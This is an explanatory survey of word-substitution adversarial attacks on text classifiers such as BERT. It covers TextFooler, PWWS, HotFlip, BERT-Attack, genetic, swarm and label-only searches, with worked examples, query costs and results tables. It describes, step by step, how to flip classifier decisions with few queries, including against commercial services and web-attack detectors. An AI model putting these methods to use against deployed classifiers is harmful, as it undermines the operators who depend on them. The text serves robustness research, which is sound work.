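# How few word substitutions flip a text classifier's decision: chosen words compared with random ones

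## What is a word substitution attack on a text classifier?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. A word substitution attack is a search for replacement words that flip the classifier's prediction, meaning that they change the predicted class, while the text should keep its meaning. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a classifier built on the language model BERT. The classifier labels the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaces "perfect", it labels the review negative with a confidence that rounds to 100%.

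The word "spotless" came from a search that tried candidate words on the classifier and kept what worked. Experiments between 2018 and 2021 found that replacing a few words chosen this way is often enough to flip a classifier's decision. Replacing at least as many words at random usually leaves the decision unchanged. The measured gap depends a good deal on what the search is allowed to change and what information it can use, so those conditions need to be defined first.

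### From words to a decision

A text classifier first converts text into numbers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words in older models and words or fragments of words in BERT. The model then maps each token to a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that it learned for that token. In the notation of *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on proving classifiers robust, the words w₁, …, w_N become vectors, and a neural network uses them to estimate the probability p(y) of each class y. The network's last layer produces one raw score z_y per class, and the usual formula for converting these scores into probabilities is p(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k), where the sum runs over all classes. The decision F(x) for a text x is the class with the highest probability.

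The margin is the distance between the predicted class's score and the point at which the decision changes. With two classes that point is 0.5, so the "perfect" review had a margin of 0.49. With four classes, the predicted class can have a probability below 0.5, and the decision changes when another class scores higher. Replacing a word changes one or a few of the input vectors, which changes every class score. If the scores move by less than the margin, the label stays the same, and only someone who can read the scores will notice the change.

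### The attack as a search problem

TextFooler, the attack that found "spotless", comes from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, who define a valid altered text x′ of an original x by two conditions:

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε

Here Sim is a function that scores the similarity of two texts between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker will accept. In practice, the altered text should also be grammatical and differ from the original in as few words as possible. Almost no attack finds the exact minimum number of changes. TextFooler stops as soon as the decision flips, and it limits the number of changes by starting with the words that most affect the model's prediction.

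Other papers combine the same elements differently. *SEP-Attack* (2026) limits distance, d(x′, x) ≤ ε, so its ε is the maximum change allowed, whereas TextFooler's is the minimum similarity required. *LBA* (2026) combines similarity and fluency into one quality measure, which the attack tries to raise within a limited number of requests to the model.

None of these formulas includes the correct answer. They rely on an assumption, stated in *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020), that x′ has the same true class as x. If a replacement turned praise into criticism, the new prediction would be correct and there would be no error to report. The constraints are meant to make the assumption hold, but there is serious doubt about how often they do.

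An attacker could also introduce typing errors or rewrite whole sentences. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which proposes a detector for altered texts, gives the usual reasons for focusing on words: spell-checkers often catch typing errors, and rewritten sentences seldom flip the prediction and tend to change the meaning.

### Four components

Each paper once used its own code, test texts and victim models, which made results hard to compare. TextAttack, the Python library that Morris and colleagues released in 2020, splits any attack into four interchangeable parts. The table shows these parts for TextFooler.

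| Component | What it settles | In TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | When the attack has succeeded | The model predicts any class other than the correct one |
| Transformation | Which changes are on offer | Swap a word for one of its 50 nearest neighbours among word vectors adjusted for synonyms |
| Constraints | Which of those changes are valid | Leave stop words ("the", "and") alone; change no word twice; keep the part of speech, with nouns and verbs interchangeable; keep word and sentence similarity above set thresholds |
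| Search method | In what order to try them | Rank words by how far the score changes when each is deleted, then replace them greedily from the top |

An attack's transformation and constraints together determine its search space, the set of altered texts it may consider. Looser rules allow more candidates and so, other things equal, more texts that flip the classifier's decision. A high success rate may therefore come from a better search method or only from looser rules, and the TextAttack library's page advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly for this reason.

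Jin and colleagues report a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but their released program uses 0.5, according to comments in the TextAttack source code. The same comments say that the original program mistakenly left out a division by π when computing the angle between sentences, and that TextAttack adjusts its threshold to reproduce the effect. Two other settings loosen the sentence check. It compares each new version with the previous version instead of the original, so a text changed in many places can end up further from the original than ε implies. It also skips texts shorter than 15 words, including the five-word review above.

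The TextAttack library is still in use, and *RTD-Guard* ran all four of its test attacks with it. Version 0.3.11 reached the Python package index in August 2026, and its page lists 21 attacks, up from 16 in the 2020 paper. The documentation now includes attacks for Chinese, French and Spanish, and the software can alter prompts and pass them to a large language model. The maintainers still describe the library as an "alpha", and its defaults can differ from the published methods. For BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from a language model, the library tries 8 candidates per word instead of the paper's 48, to save time.

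### Where replacement words come from

Attacking is easiest when any word in the vocabulary can be used as a replacement. In their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) call this the most effective option, but add that the resulting text is likely to be ungrammatical and to lose its meaning. Attacks that aim for plausible text instead take replacements from one of three narrower sources.

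The oldest source of replacement words is a thesaurus or a lexical database such as WordNet, which groups English words by shared meaning. Most words have several senses, though, and the list often gives no way to identify which one the sentence uses.

An attack can also find candidates using word vectors. Words that occur in similar contexts have nearby vectors, so the attack can take a word's nearest neighbours as candidates. But "fast" and "slow" also occur in similar contexts, as do "east" and "west". Counter-fitting, a processing step after training, fixes much of this problem by pulling synonyms together and pushing merely related words apart. TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors. These vectors still give each word the same position in every sentence, so a substitute can match the wrong sense of a word. In a sample on the TextAttack page, a counter-fitted swap with word similarity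 held to at least 0.8 turns "the lord of the rings" into "the lordy of the piercings".

The third source is a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words. The attack hides a word and takes the model's top predictions for the gap as candidate substitutes. Because the model uses the surrounding sentence, Roth and colleagues judge its suggestions better than those of the other sources, and rare, conspicuous words seldom appear. This method is slower because the attack must compute new suggestions for every text. A word that fits the gap may also change the meaning, as when "dull" replaces "perfect" in "a perfect performance". Attacks of this type, including BERT-Attack, therefore add a check on sentence similarity.

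### What the attacker may see

Attackers also differ in what they can learn from the model. An attacker with full access to its parameters can compute gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each word's vector would change the model's error. One backward pass through the network gives these estimates for every word. They are approximate, because swapping a word is not a small change, but Roth and colleagues find that the search usually succeeds anyway.

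TextFooler assumes an attacker with less access, who knows nothing about the model's design or training data and can only submit texts and see the predicted class and its confidence. Each submission is a query. To learn how much a word matters, the attacker must delete it and query the model again, so a 20-word text takes about 20 queries before the first replacement.

The attack is much harder when the attacker sees only labels. Suppose deleting a word lowers the confidence in "positive" from 0.99 to 0.60. The scores would show that the word is a promising target, but the label is "positive" both times. *PivotAttack* (2026) and *LBA* both work with labels alone and within a fixed query budget. *SEP-Attack* searches on substitute models, then tries a set of finished texts on the real target and counts a success if any of them changes the target's decision.

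Query counts can't be compared directly between attacks with different levels of access to the classifier. In *WADBERT* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect malicious web requests, a gradient-based attack needed an average of 6.93 queries per text on one test set and 56.72 on another. The paper cautions against comparing these counts with those of attacks that don't use gradients, since gradients provide information that the other attacks must get through queries.

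### Why trying everything fails

Even with unlimited access, an attacker could not test every altered text. If a text has W words and each has T possible replacements, every position has T + 1 options, including the original word. Yoo and colleagues calculate that this gives (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts, excluding the unchanged original. A 20-word text with 5 replacements per word has 6^20 − 1 altered versions, or about 3.7 million billion. Testing them all at a thousand queries a second would take more than 100,000 years.

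There are far fewer variants when only a few words change. The same text has 100 variants with exactly one replacement (20 × 5) and 4,750 with exactly two (190 pairs of positions, each with 25 combinations). At four replacements there are already about 3 million. An attacker could therefore test every variant of a short sentence to see whether one or two replacements flip the decision, but beyond that every practical attack relies on a heuristic that examines a tiny part of the space. A failed attack doesn't show that no flip exists, because the search may have missed it. The accuracy a classifier retains under attack is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against the best possible attack in the same space.

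### Measuring an attack

The TextAttack tutorial includes a deliberately silly attack on a BERT classifier that sorts news articles by topic. The attack can only replace words with "banana". A greedy search chooses which words to replace, and the altered text doesn't have to keep its meaning. The classifier labels all ten original articles correctly, but the attack flips its decision on eight of them.

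- The attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that the attack flips, is 80%.
- After-attack accuracy, the share of all test texts still classified correctly, falls from 100% to 20%.
- The perturbation rate, the share of words replaced, averages 18.71%.
- The search uses 934 queries per article on average.

One of the articles, about a card fraud unit, moves from science and technology to world news after a single "banana".

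The first two figures add up to 100% only because the classifier made no errors before the attack. If it had classified 90 of 100 texts correctly and an attack flipped 72 of those, the success rate would again be 80% (72 of 90), but after-attack accuracy would be 18%. A weak classifier can therefore have low after-attack accuracy even when the attack flips few of its correct decisions.

### The usual test sets and models

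Five collections of English text appear repeatedly. The lengths below are averages reported by Jin and colleagues, and the last column shows what share of an average text one replaced word makes up.

| Test set | Texts and classes | Average words | One word is |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 20 | 5% |
| AG News | News items in four topics | 43 | 2.3% |
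| Yelp | Reviews of businesses, positive or negative | 152 | 0.7% |
| IMDB | Full film reviews, positive or negative | 215 | 0.5% |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs: the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither | 8 | 12.5% |

For SNLI, the length is that of the hypothesis, the second sentence of each pair and the only part that TextFooler changes. Percentages can be misleading because text lengths differ so much between datasets. A perturbation rate of 10% means two words in an MR sentence and more than twenty in an IMDB review.

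Researchers usually attack a sample of the test set. Jin and colleagues drew 1,000 texts from each test set, and Yoo and colleagues used 500 for MR. With 1,000 texts, chance can shift the measured accuracy by up to about three percentage points either way, so small differences between separately drawn samples are weak evidence of a real difference.

Most of the attacked classifiers are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) or BERT models. An LSTM processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary. The version Jin and colleagues trained has a single layer that processes the text in both directions. BERT, which Google published in 2018, relates all the words of a text to one another through 12 layers with 110 million parameters. It is trained on a large body of general text before being adapted to a classification task.

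## How does an attacker find the words to change?

TextFooler ranks the words of a text by deleting each in turn, then tries synonyms, starting with the highest-ranked word. Most other attacks follow the same basic steps but differ in how they rank the words, where they get replacements and how many combinations they test.

### TextFooler step by step

The attack starts from a text x that the model correctly assigns to class Y. Let p_Y(x) be the model's probability for that class and x∖w the text without the word w. The importance of w is the drop that its deletion causes:

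I(w) = p_Y(x) − p_Y(x∖w)

Sometimes the deletion alone flips the prediction to another class Z. In that case Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new class's probability:

I(w) = [p_Y(x) − p_Y(x∖w)] + [p_Z(x∖w) − p_Z(x)]

With two classes, the second bracket equals the first, so a word's importance doubles if deleting it flips the decision. This never changes the order of the words, because such a deletion already causes a larger drop than one that doesn't flip the decision. With four news topics, the second bracket can move a word up the list.

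Once every word has a score, the attack proceeds as follows.

1. Discard the stop words and sort the rest by importance.
2. For the top word, collect up to 50 synonyms above the minimum word similarity.
3. Drop candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text and drop those that lower the sentence similarity too far. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns both versions into vectors for this comparison.
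5. Query the classifier with every version that is left.
6. If any of them flips the decision, keep the one most similar to the original text and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers p_Y most and return to step 2 with the next word.

The attack leaves a word unchanged if no candidate lowers the score, and it fails if it reaches the end of the list without flipping the classifier's decision. Because the attack changes each word at most once, it cannot revise an early choice that combines badly with later ones.

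### An eight-word example

In this example, the review and all the scores are invented. A classifier labels the review "A slow start but a truly wonderful ending" positive with a probability of 0.88.

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" without it | Importance | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.00 | stop word |
| slow | 0.95 | −0.07 | 5 |
| start | 0.87 | 0.01 | 4 |
| but | 0.80 | 0.08 | stop word |
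| a | 0.88 | 0.00 | stop word |
| truly | 0.79 | 0.09 | 2 |
| wonderful | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1 |
| ending | 0.85 | 0.03 | 3 |

Deleting "wonderful" flips the decision, so its importance is (0.88 − 0.42) + (0.58 − 0.12) = 0.92. "Slow" has a negative importance because the review looks more positive without it.

The attack now looks for replacements, starting with one for "wonderful". For simplicity, the table lists only a few candidates, every similarity is measured against the original review, and the minimum allowed similarity is 0.80.

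| Word | Candidate | Same part of speech | Sentence similarity | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | marvellous | yes | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| wonderful | terrific | yes | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| wonderful | wondrous | yes | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| wonderful | miraculous | yes | 0.74 | no query |
| wonderful | wonderfully | no | no check | no query |
| truly | really | yes | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| truly | genuinely | yes | 0.89 | 0.47 |
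| truly | honestly | yes | 0.85 | 0.38 |

None of the three valid synonyms for "wonderful" flips the decision. The attack keeps "wondrous", which lowers the probability of a positive label to 0.63, and then tries replacements for "truly". Two of them flip the decision. "Honestly" lowers the probability further, but "genuinely" keeps the sentence closer to the original, so the attack returns "A slow start but a genuinely wondrous ending". The classifier labels this sentence negative with a probability of 0.53.

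The search took 15 queries: one for the original review, eight for the deletions and six for the candidates. Three of the deletion queries tested stop words, which the attack could not replace.

### Other ways to rank the words

Deleting "wonderful" lowered the score by 0.46, but the best permitted synonym lowered it by only 0.25. Deletion measures how much the classifier relies on a word, but all the word's valid synonyms can affect the score just as much as the word itself. Ranking words by deletion can therefore lead the attacker to target a word that has no useful substitute.

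PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) addresses this problem by including the replacement in the ranking. It comes from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. The method first computes each word's saliency S, the drop in the correct class's probability when a marker for an unknown word takes its place. It then tests every synonym of every word and notes ΔP*, the largest drop that any synonym of that word achieves. The ranking score is the product

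H(w_i) = softmax(S)_i · ΔP*_i, where softmax(S)_i = exp(S_i) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The second factor, the drop from each word's best synonym, usually determines the order. Two saliencies in the same text differ by at most 1, so one word's softmax weight is at most e (about 2.7) times another's. The drops can easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet. It also replaces names with the most frequent name of the same type in texts of the other classes, so a place name is replaced with another place name. Ren and colleagues consider this a slight change of meaning, although the new sentence refers to a different place.

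Other attacks rank words by masking alone, without testing synonyms. They replace each word in turn with a mask or an unknown-word marker, which keeps the other words in position. Yoo and colleagues compared search methods on BERT within identical search spaces and found that ranking by masking and ranking by deletion performed about equally well in every test.

### Estimating a swap from the gradient

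An attacker who can read the model's parameters can estimate the effect of a replacement without trying it. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for classifiers that read text letter by letter. In one of its examples, turning "mood" into "mooP" changes the predicted topic of a news item about Soweto from world news to science and technology.

*OutFlip* (2021) writes out the same estimate for whole words. It represents the word at position i as a list x_i with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, containing a 1 for the word that is there and 0 everywhere else. Replacing word a with word b moves the 1 from one entry to the other. If J is the model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct class less probability, then the change in loss is approximately

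ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_i^(b) − ∂J/∂x_i^(a)

In a model that turns words into vectors, this equals (e_b − e_a) · g_i, where e_a and e_b are the vectors of the two words and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at position i.

In a toy example with two-dimensional word vectors, the gradient of the loss is (2, −1) and the vector for "good" is (0.5, 0.8). Replacing "good" with "decent", at (0.7, 0.4), changes the vector by (0.2, −0.4), so the estimated change in loss is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Replacing it with "great", at (0.4, 0.9), changes the vector by (−0.1, 0.1), so the estimate is −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3. The attacker would choose "decent" because it is the one estimated to raise the loss.

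The attacker can use the gradients for all positions to score every word in the vocabulary at every position at once, and so choose the position and the replacement together. These scores are estimates, so when HotFlip makes several changes, it computes new gradients after each one.

Because the estimate ignores meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues added constraints when they attacked a sentiment classifier that reads whole words. The replacement had to have a similarity above 0.8 to the original word and be the same part of speech, and the attack could not replace stop words. With one or two swaps, it flipped only 41 reviews, 2% of those that the model had classified correctly. In one of the odd successes, changing "good" to "terrific" flipped a negative review that calls "Enigma" a good name for a deliberately obtuse film.

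An attacker can also use gradients only to rank words, then choose the replacements with ordinary queries to the classifier. Yoo and colleagues ranked words by the length of the gradient vector, which measures how sensitive the loss is to a word but not whether a particular synonym would raise or lower the loss. Ranking words by deleting or masking them did as well or better in 12 of their 15 comparisons.

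### Searching without a fixed order

A full greedy search tests every valid replacement at every position without ranking the words first, keeps the single best change, and repeats this on the new text. It can therefore account for changes in a word's importance, such as when replacing "wonderful" makes "truly" more important than it was in the original review. TextFooler misses these changes because it ranks the words only once.

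Beam search keeps several partly altered texts after each round instead of one. With a beam width of 8, it tries all single changes to each of the eight best texts and keeps the best eight results. It can therefore keep a change that looks mediocre at first and later find another that works well with it.

A genetic algorithm also works on many versions at once, but relies partly on chance. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes one called GAversary. It begins with 60 versions of the text, each with up to five random positions changed. It repeatedly selects pairs of versions, favouring those closest to a flip, and combines them by taking each replacement from either parent with equal probability. If one version of the review contains "wondrous" and another "genuinely", their offspring may contain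 both. A mutation step then picks a random word and replaces it with the candidate that lowers the score most. The search ends when a version flips the decision or after a set number of generations. In trials of up to 100 generations, results did not improve after the 20th.

In the best case, GAversary cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, an attack that takes its replacements from a masked language model, cut it to 27.6%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GAversary's genetic search, because GAversary also has no constraint on part of speech or sentence similarity and changes almost twice as many words as BAE.

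*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) adapts particle swarm optimisation to text, also using 60 versions and up to 20 rounds. Each version starts with one random replacement. In every round it may copy words from its own best earlier state and from the best state that any version has reached. The probability of moving towards its own best state falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the search, while the probability of moving towards the shared best rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the versions explore separately at first and then converge. Random mutations add new replacements, but they become rarer as more words change and stop once half the text is different.

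Zang and colleagues combined this search with a new source of replacements, HowNet. This database labels the senses of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same labels as a sense of the other. HowNet yields more candidates than WordNet, which has few or no synonyms for many words.

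### Letting BERT propose the replacements

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one copy of BERT to attack another that has been adapted to classification. It ranks words by masking them, but leaves the original word in place when it looks for replacements. If it masked "cat" in "I like the cat", the model might just as well suggest "dog". Keeping "cat" in the input tends to produce suggestions closer in meaning. It also lets the attack get candidates for every position from a single pass of the language model.

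For sentiment tasks, the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms from the suggestions. BERT splits rare words into fragments, so the attack combines suggestions for the fragments and keeps the combinations that the language model scores as most plausible.

Li and colleagues report that BERT-Attack makes 454 queries per IMDB review, against 1,134 for TextFooler and 6,493 for an earlier genetic attack. On AG News the figures are 213, 357 and 3,495. BERT-Attack makes fewer queries than TextFooler partly because it stops at the first candidate that flips the decision, while TextFooler tests all candidates for a word and then picks the most similar. The attacks also draw on different replacements, so the query counts don't show which one searches better.

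### What choosing well costs

Suppose a text has W words, each word has T valid replacements, and the attack must replace k words to flip the decision. Deletion ranking takes about W + kT queries, one per word for the ranking and then T for each word it replaces. Full greedy search takes about kWT, because every round tests all the replacements for every word not yet changed. With 150 words, five replacements each and four changes, deletion ranking takes 170 queries and full greedy search takes 2,970.

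If a text twice as long also needs twice as many changes, deletion ranking takes 340 queries and greedy search almost 12,000. The number of queries grows in proportion to length for ranking and with the square of length for greedy search. Beam search needs the greedy number of queries multiplied by the beam width.

The number of queries TextFooler needs against BERT grows roughly linearly with text length. Jin and colleagues report 166 queries for MR sentences, 357 for AG News, 827 for Yelp and 1,134 for IMDB, or between five and just over eight queries per word.

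Yoo and colleagues made the clearest comparison of search methods, giving each method the same replacements and constraints. The table shows their results for BERT on Yelp reviews with HowNet replacements. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Search method | Attack success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by gradient length | 77.6% | 189 |
| Ranking by masking | 92.3% | 344 |
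| Ranking by deletion | 91.9% | 364 |
| PWWS | 95.1% | 1,300 |
| Greedy | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.3% | 11,015 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Particle swarm | 96.6% | 62,346 |

Compared with deletion ranking, greedy search raises the success rate by 1.3 percentage points but needs ten times as many queries, and the particle swarm raises it by 4.7 points but needs 171 times as many. The genetic algorithm is hard to justify, because it had a higher success rate than beam search in only one of 15 comparisons and used more queries in 11 of the 15. PWWS does well in this table, but in 8 of the 15 comparisons it used more queries than full greedy search, which had the higher success rate on average.

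Yelp reviews are long, which favours ranking. On single MR sentences with the same type of replacement, greedy search raised the success rate from 53.6% to 78.6%, while the average number of queries rose only from 59 to 214. A short text probably has too few other words to make up for a poor early choice. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and ranking for longer texts or when time is short.

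An attacker using a paid service also has to pay for queries. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, estimated that 1,000 queries to Google's text analysis service would cost $0.50 to $1. At that rate, flipping one review costs less than 40 cents with deletion ranking and $31 to $62 with the particle swarm. The service's operator may also notice tens of thousands of nearly identical texts.

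### Getting by with fewer queries

Ranking the words in a long text takes many queries. An attacker can use fewer by deleting whole stretches of text at a time. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024) splits the text in half, keeps the half whose removal lowers the score more, and repeats until one word is left. In a 215-word review, this takes about 16 queries instead of 215.

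The halving method saves queries on the first word, but it must search again for each additional word, while deletion ranking ranks all the words once. When both could change as many words as necessary, halving took more queries than deletion ranking: 746 against 578 for BERT on IMDB, and 415 against 372 on Yelp.

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its attack first removes whole sentences or other large segments to find the most influential one. Once a segment contains no more than 10% of the text, the attack deletes its words one at a time. This avoids most single-word deletions but still compares individual words in the most influential segment.

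They report a reduction of up to 25.82%. In their example, an attack on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, took 362 queries on IMDB, compared with 484 for the halving method. Ordinary word-by-word ranking took 425, so the saving over the usual method is about 15%, with a success rate of 98% instead of 99% and slightly more words changed. On short texts, the best variant depends on the test set. Splitting AG News items by sentence raised the number of queries for DistilBERT from 153 to at least 160, but splitting them into three equal segments lowered it to 138.

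An attacker can reduce the number of queries further by learning from earlier attacks. Li and Yang fit a simple statistical model to all past queries, successful or not, to predict which words are promising targets. They also record which direction in the space of word vectors has lowered the score most, and test only synonyms that lie in a similar direction. Added to TextFooler, the method cut the average number of queries on IMDB from 1,134 to 404 with almost no change in after-attack accuracy. They report reductions by a factor of 3 to 30, but the largest come from the genetic attack, for which they also used a much smaller population. For TextFooler the factor is between about 2 and 3.

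Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, take this idea further and prepare a dictionary of substitutions in advance. They chose 200 frequent words from IMDB reviews, attacked 100 reviews containing each word and recorded every substitution that helped to flip a decision. Each entry receives a score based on four things:

- how much the substitution lowers the model's confidence
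- how much a simple approximation of the classifier attributes to the new word
- how often the substitution has worked
- how far it changes the meaning

One dictionary of substitutions turns positive reviews negative, and another does the reverse. The two overlap very little, even after swapping the old and new words in one of them. Changing "brilliant" to "brainy" works well in a positive review, but the reverse change does not necessarily help turn a negative review positive.

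To attack a new review, the program looks up its words and applies the highest-scoring substitutions until the decision flips, up to a limit of 30. It then undoes any substitutions that weren't needed. Against BERT on IMDB, this attack averaged 27.49 queries and flipped 99.70% of the reviews. TextFooler averaged 106.73 queries, and E2A, an earlier attack that learns which words matter from a separate dataset, averaged 39.26.

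These averages exclude the queries that built the dictionary and the 2,000 practice attacks that refined its scores. Without the practice attacks, the average was 29.11. An attacker can avoid sending the preparatory queries to the target by building the dictionary on a similar model, and the average then rises only to 30.01. However, Enhos and colleagues note that the best substitutions differ between types of model, and they developed the attack only for English film reviews with two classes. Their figure for TextFooler is less than a tenth of the 1,134 that Jin and colleagues reported for the same test set. Enhos and colleagues attacked a BERT model trained on only 1,000 reviews, which may have made it easier to attack, so their averages can be compared with each other but not with those from other papers.

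### When only the label is visible

All the rankings above need scores or gradients, but a service can easily hide its confidence scores to make attacks harder, as *TextDecepter* (2020) points out. Deleting one word often leaves the label unchanged, so many attacks that see only the label start by finding any altered text with the wrong label, however crude. They then bring that text closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) is an early example that uses a genetic algorithm for the second phase. *SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler procedure with three steps.

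1. Replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label changes. The review might become "A sluggish beginning but a sincerely wondrous finish", which the classifier calls negative.
2. Put original words back, starting with those that restore the most similarity, as long as the label stays wrong. "Slow", "start" and "ending" might return in this way.
3. Exchange the remaining replacements for closer synonyms that still keep the wrong label, for instance "genuinely" for "sincerely".

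The attack repeats the second and third steps and returns the version most similar to the original. To save queries in the third step, it first samples a few synonyms to find one that keeps the label wrong. It then tries only synonyms that are closer to this one than to the original word, starting with those most similar to the original, and takes the first that works.

The random start determines whether the attack succeeds, and the later steps only improve the text. For BERT on MR, the random start reduced accuracy from 85% to 1%. It can change almost every content word and draw again after each failure, so it has far more chances to succeed than a single random substitution of a few words. Liu and colleagues tested budgets of 100 to 1,000 queries per text. The procedure also worked on commercial services from Google and Alibaba. Hiding the scores makes it harder to find the important words,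 but an attacker can still identify them by checking which replacements are needed to keep the wrong label.

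## How few substitutions are enough?

In a sentence of about 20 words, one to four replacements are usually enough to flip the decision of a BERT classifier of the kind researchers attacked between 2018 and 2021. In a review of 130 to 225 words, the average number of replacements ranges from about 4 to 21, depending mainly on how thoroughly the attack searches. If the attacker can use almost any word, not just synonyms, one replacement is often enough.

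### The TextFooler results

Jin and colleagues reported the best-known figures in 2019. The table shows their results for TextFooler against BERT.

| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 3 of 20 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 13 of 215 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 21 of 152 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 9 of 43 |
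| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 1 or 2 of 8 |

The last column multiplies the average share of words changed by the average text length, which gives only a rough count of the words changed. Suppose an attack changes three words in a 10-word text and three in a 30-word text. The shares are 30% and 10%, which average 20%. The average length is 20 words, so the column would show four words, although the attack changed three each time.

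Perturbation rates normally cover only the texts that an attack flips. On MR, BERT still classified 11.5% of the texts correctly after the attack. Flipping those texts would take more substitutions or different ones, so an average that included them would be higher. Some may not flip with any permitted set of synonyms, in which case an average over all texts would be undefined.

Fooling older classifiers took fewer changes. Jin and colleagues also attacked a convolutional network, which processes three to five consecutive words at a time. TextFooler cut its accuracy on IMDB from 89.2% to zero by changing 3.5% of the words, or about 8 per review. Against an LSTM, it changed 5.1%, or about 11 words. Jin and colleagues write that successful attacks on IMDB changed 10 words or fewer per review, but of the three classifiers' averages, only the convolutional network's is that low.

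These numbers were low at the time. An earlier genetic attack on an LSTM had changed 14.7% of the words in IMDB reviews, about 32 per review, and flipped the classifier's decision on slightly fewer reviews.

### Fewer changes with a better search

TextFooler ranks the words once and keeps every replacement that lowers the score, however slightly, so some replacements add to the count but contribute almost nothing to the flip. When Yoo and colleagues compared search methods within identical search spaces, they also measured how much a better search reduces the number of replacements, counting only texts that all the methods had flipped. The table shows their results for BERT with HowNet replacements.

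| Search method | Words changed, Yelp | Words changed, MR |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 8 | 2.42% | 6.10% |
| Greedy | 2.52% | 6.14% |
| PWWS | 3.11% | 6.22% |
| Genetic algorithm | 4.21% | 6.41% |
| Ranking by masking | 4.73% | 7.77% |
| Ranking by deletion | 5.10% | 7.69% |
| Ranking by gradient length | 5.58% | 8.25% |
| Particle swarm | 6.08% | 6.46% |

In a 152-word Yelp review, deletion ranking changes about eight words, and greedy or beam search changes just under four. The difference is much smaller on MR, where even deletion ranking changes only one or two words per sentence. The particle swarm flipped the most Yelp reviews in this search space but also changed the most words, because its score rises as the probability of the correct class falls, regardless of how many words have changed.

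Substitution rates are hard to compare across search spaces. On Yelp, attacks using deletion ranking changed 5.10% of the words with HowNet replacements, 6.85% with counter-fitted vectors and 9.38% with WordNet. TextFooler, which also ranks by deletion, changed 13.9% in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

Stricter constraints can raise or lower the average share of words changed. They rule out effective replacements, so a flip may take more words. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's check on sentence similarity, the share of words changed on IMDB fell from 6.1% to 4.0%, or from about 13 words to 9. But stricter constraints also make the attack fail on difficult texts, which then drop out of the average. With counter-fitted vectors, deletion ranking flipped only 33.7% of the Yelp reviews, so its average of 6.85% of words changed covers only the easiest third.

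Papers may differ in which words they count. On SNLI, Yoo and colleagues report that greedy search changed 5.02% of the words. The average hypothesis has eight words, so changing just one would change 12.5% of it. They presumably counted the words of the premise as well.

Counts from 2026 need the same caution. GAversary, the genetic attack by Singh and colleagues, changed 20.74% of the words in MR sentences when it attacked BERT, or about 4 in every 20. That is more than TextFooler changed in 2019, but GAversary starts from versions with up to five changes and has no penalty for adding more, so the higher count doesn't mean that BERT has become harder to flip. GAversary cut BERT's accuracy to 19.51%. In the same tests, BAE changed 13.73% of the words and left accuracy at 36.49%, while A2T, which ranks words by gradients, changed 12.03% and left it at 59.76%.

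In *WADBERT*, TextFooler changed 7.05% of the words on one set of web requests and 2.00% on another. The paper warns that such figures don't guarantee that an altered request is still valid or still carries out the same attack.

### The true minimum

If an attack flips a decision by changing eight words, the smallest sufficient number is at most eight, but it could be two. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) defines the robustness radius R of a classifier on a given text as the largest r for which it assigns the correct class to every permitted version of the text with at most r replaced words. The minimum number of replacements that flips the decision is therefore R + 1.

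An attack that succeeds with k changes shows that R is at most k − 1. A lower bound on R requires a proof that covers every permitted text. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) computes both upper and lower bounds, but on the distance between word vectors rather than the number of words changed.

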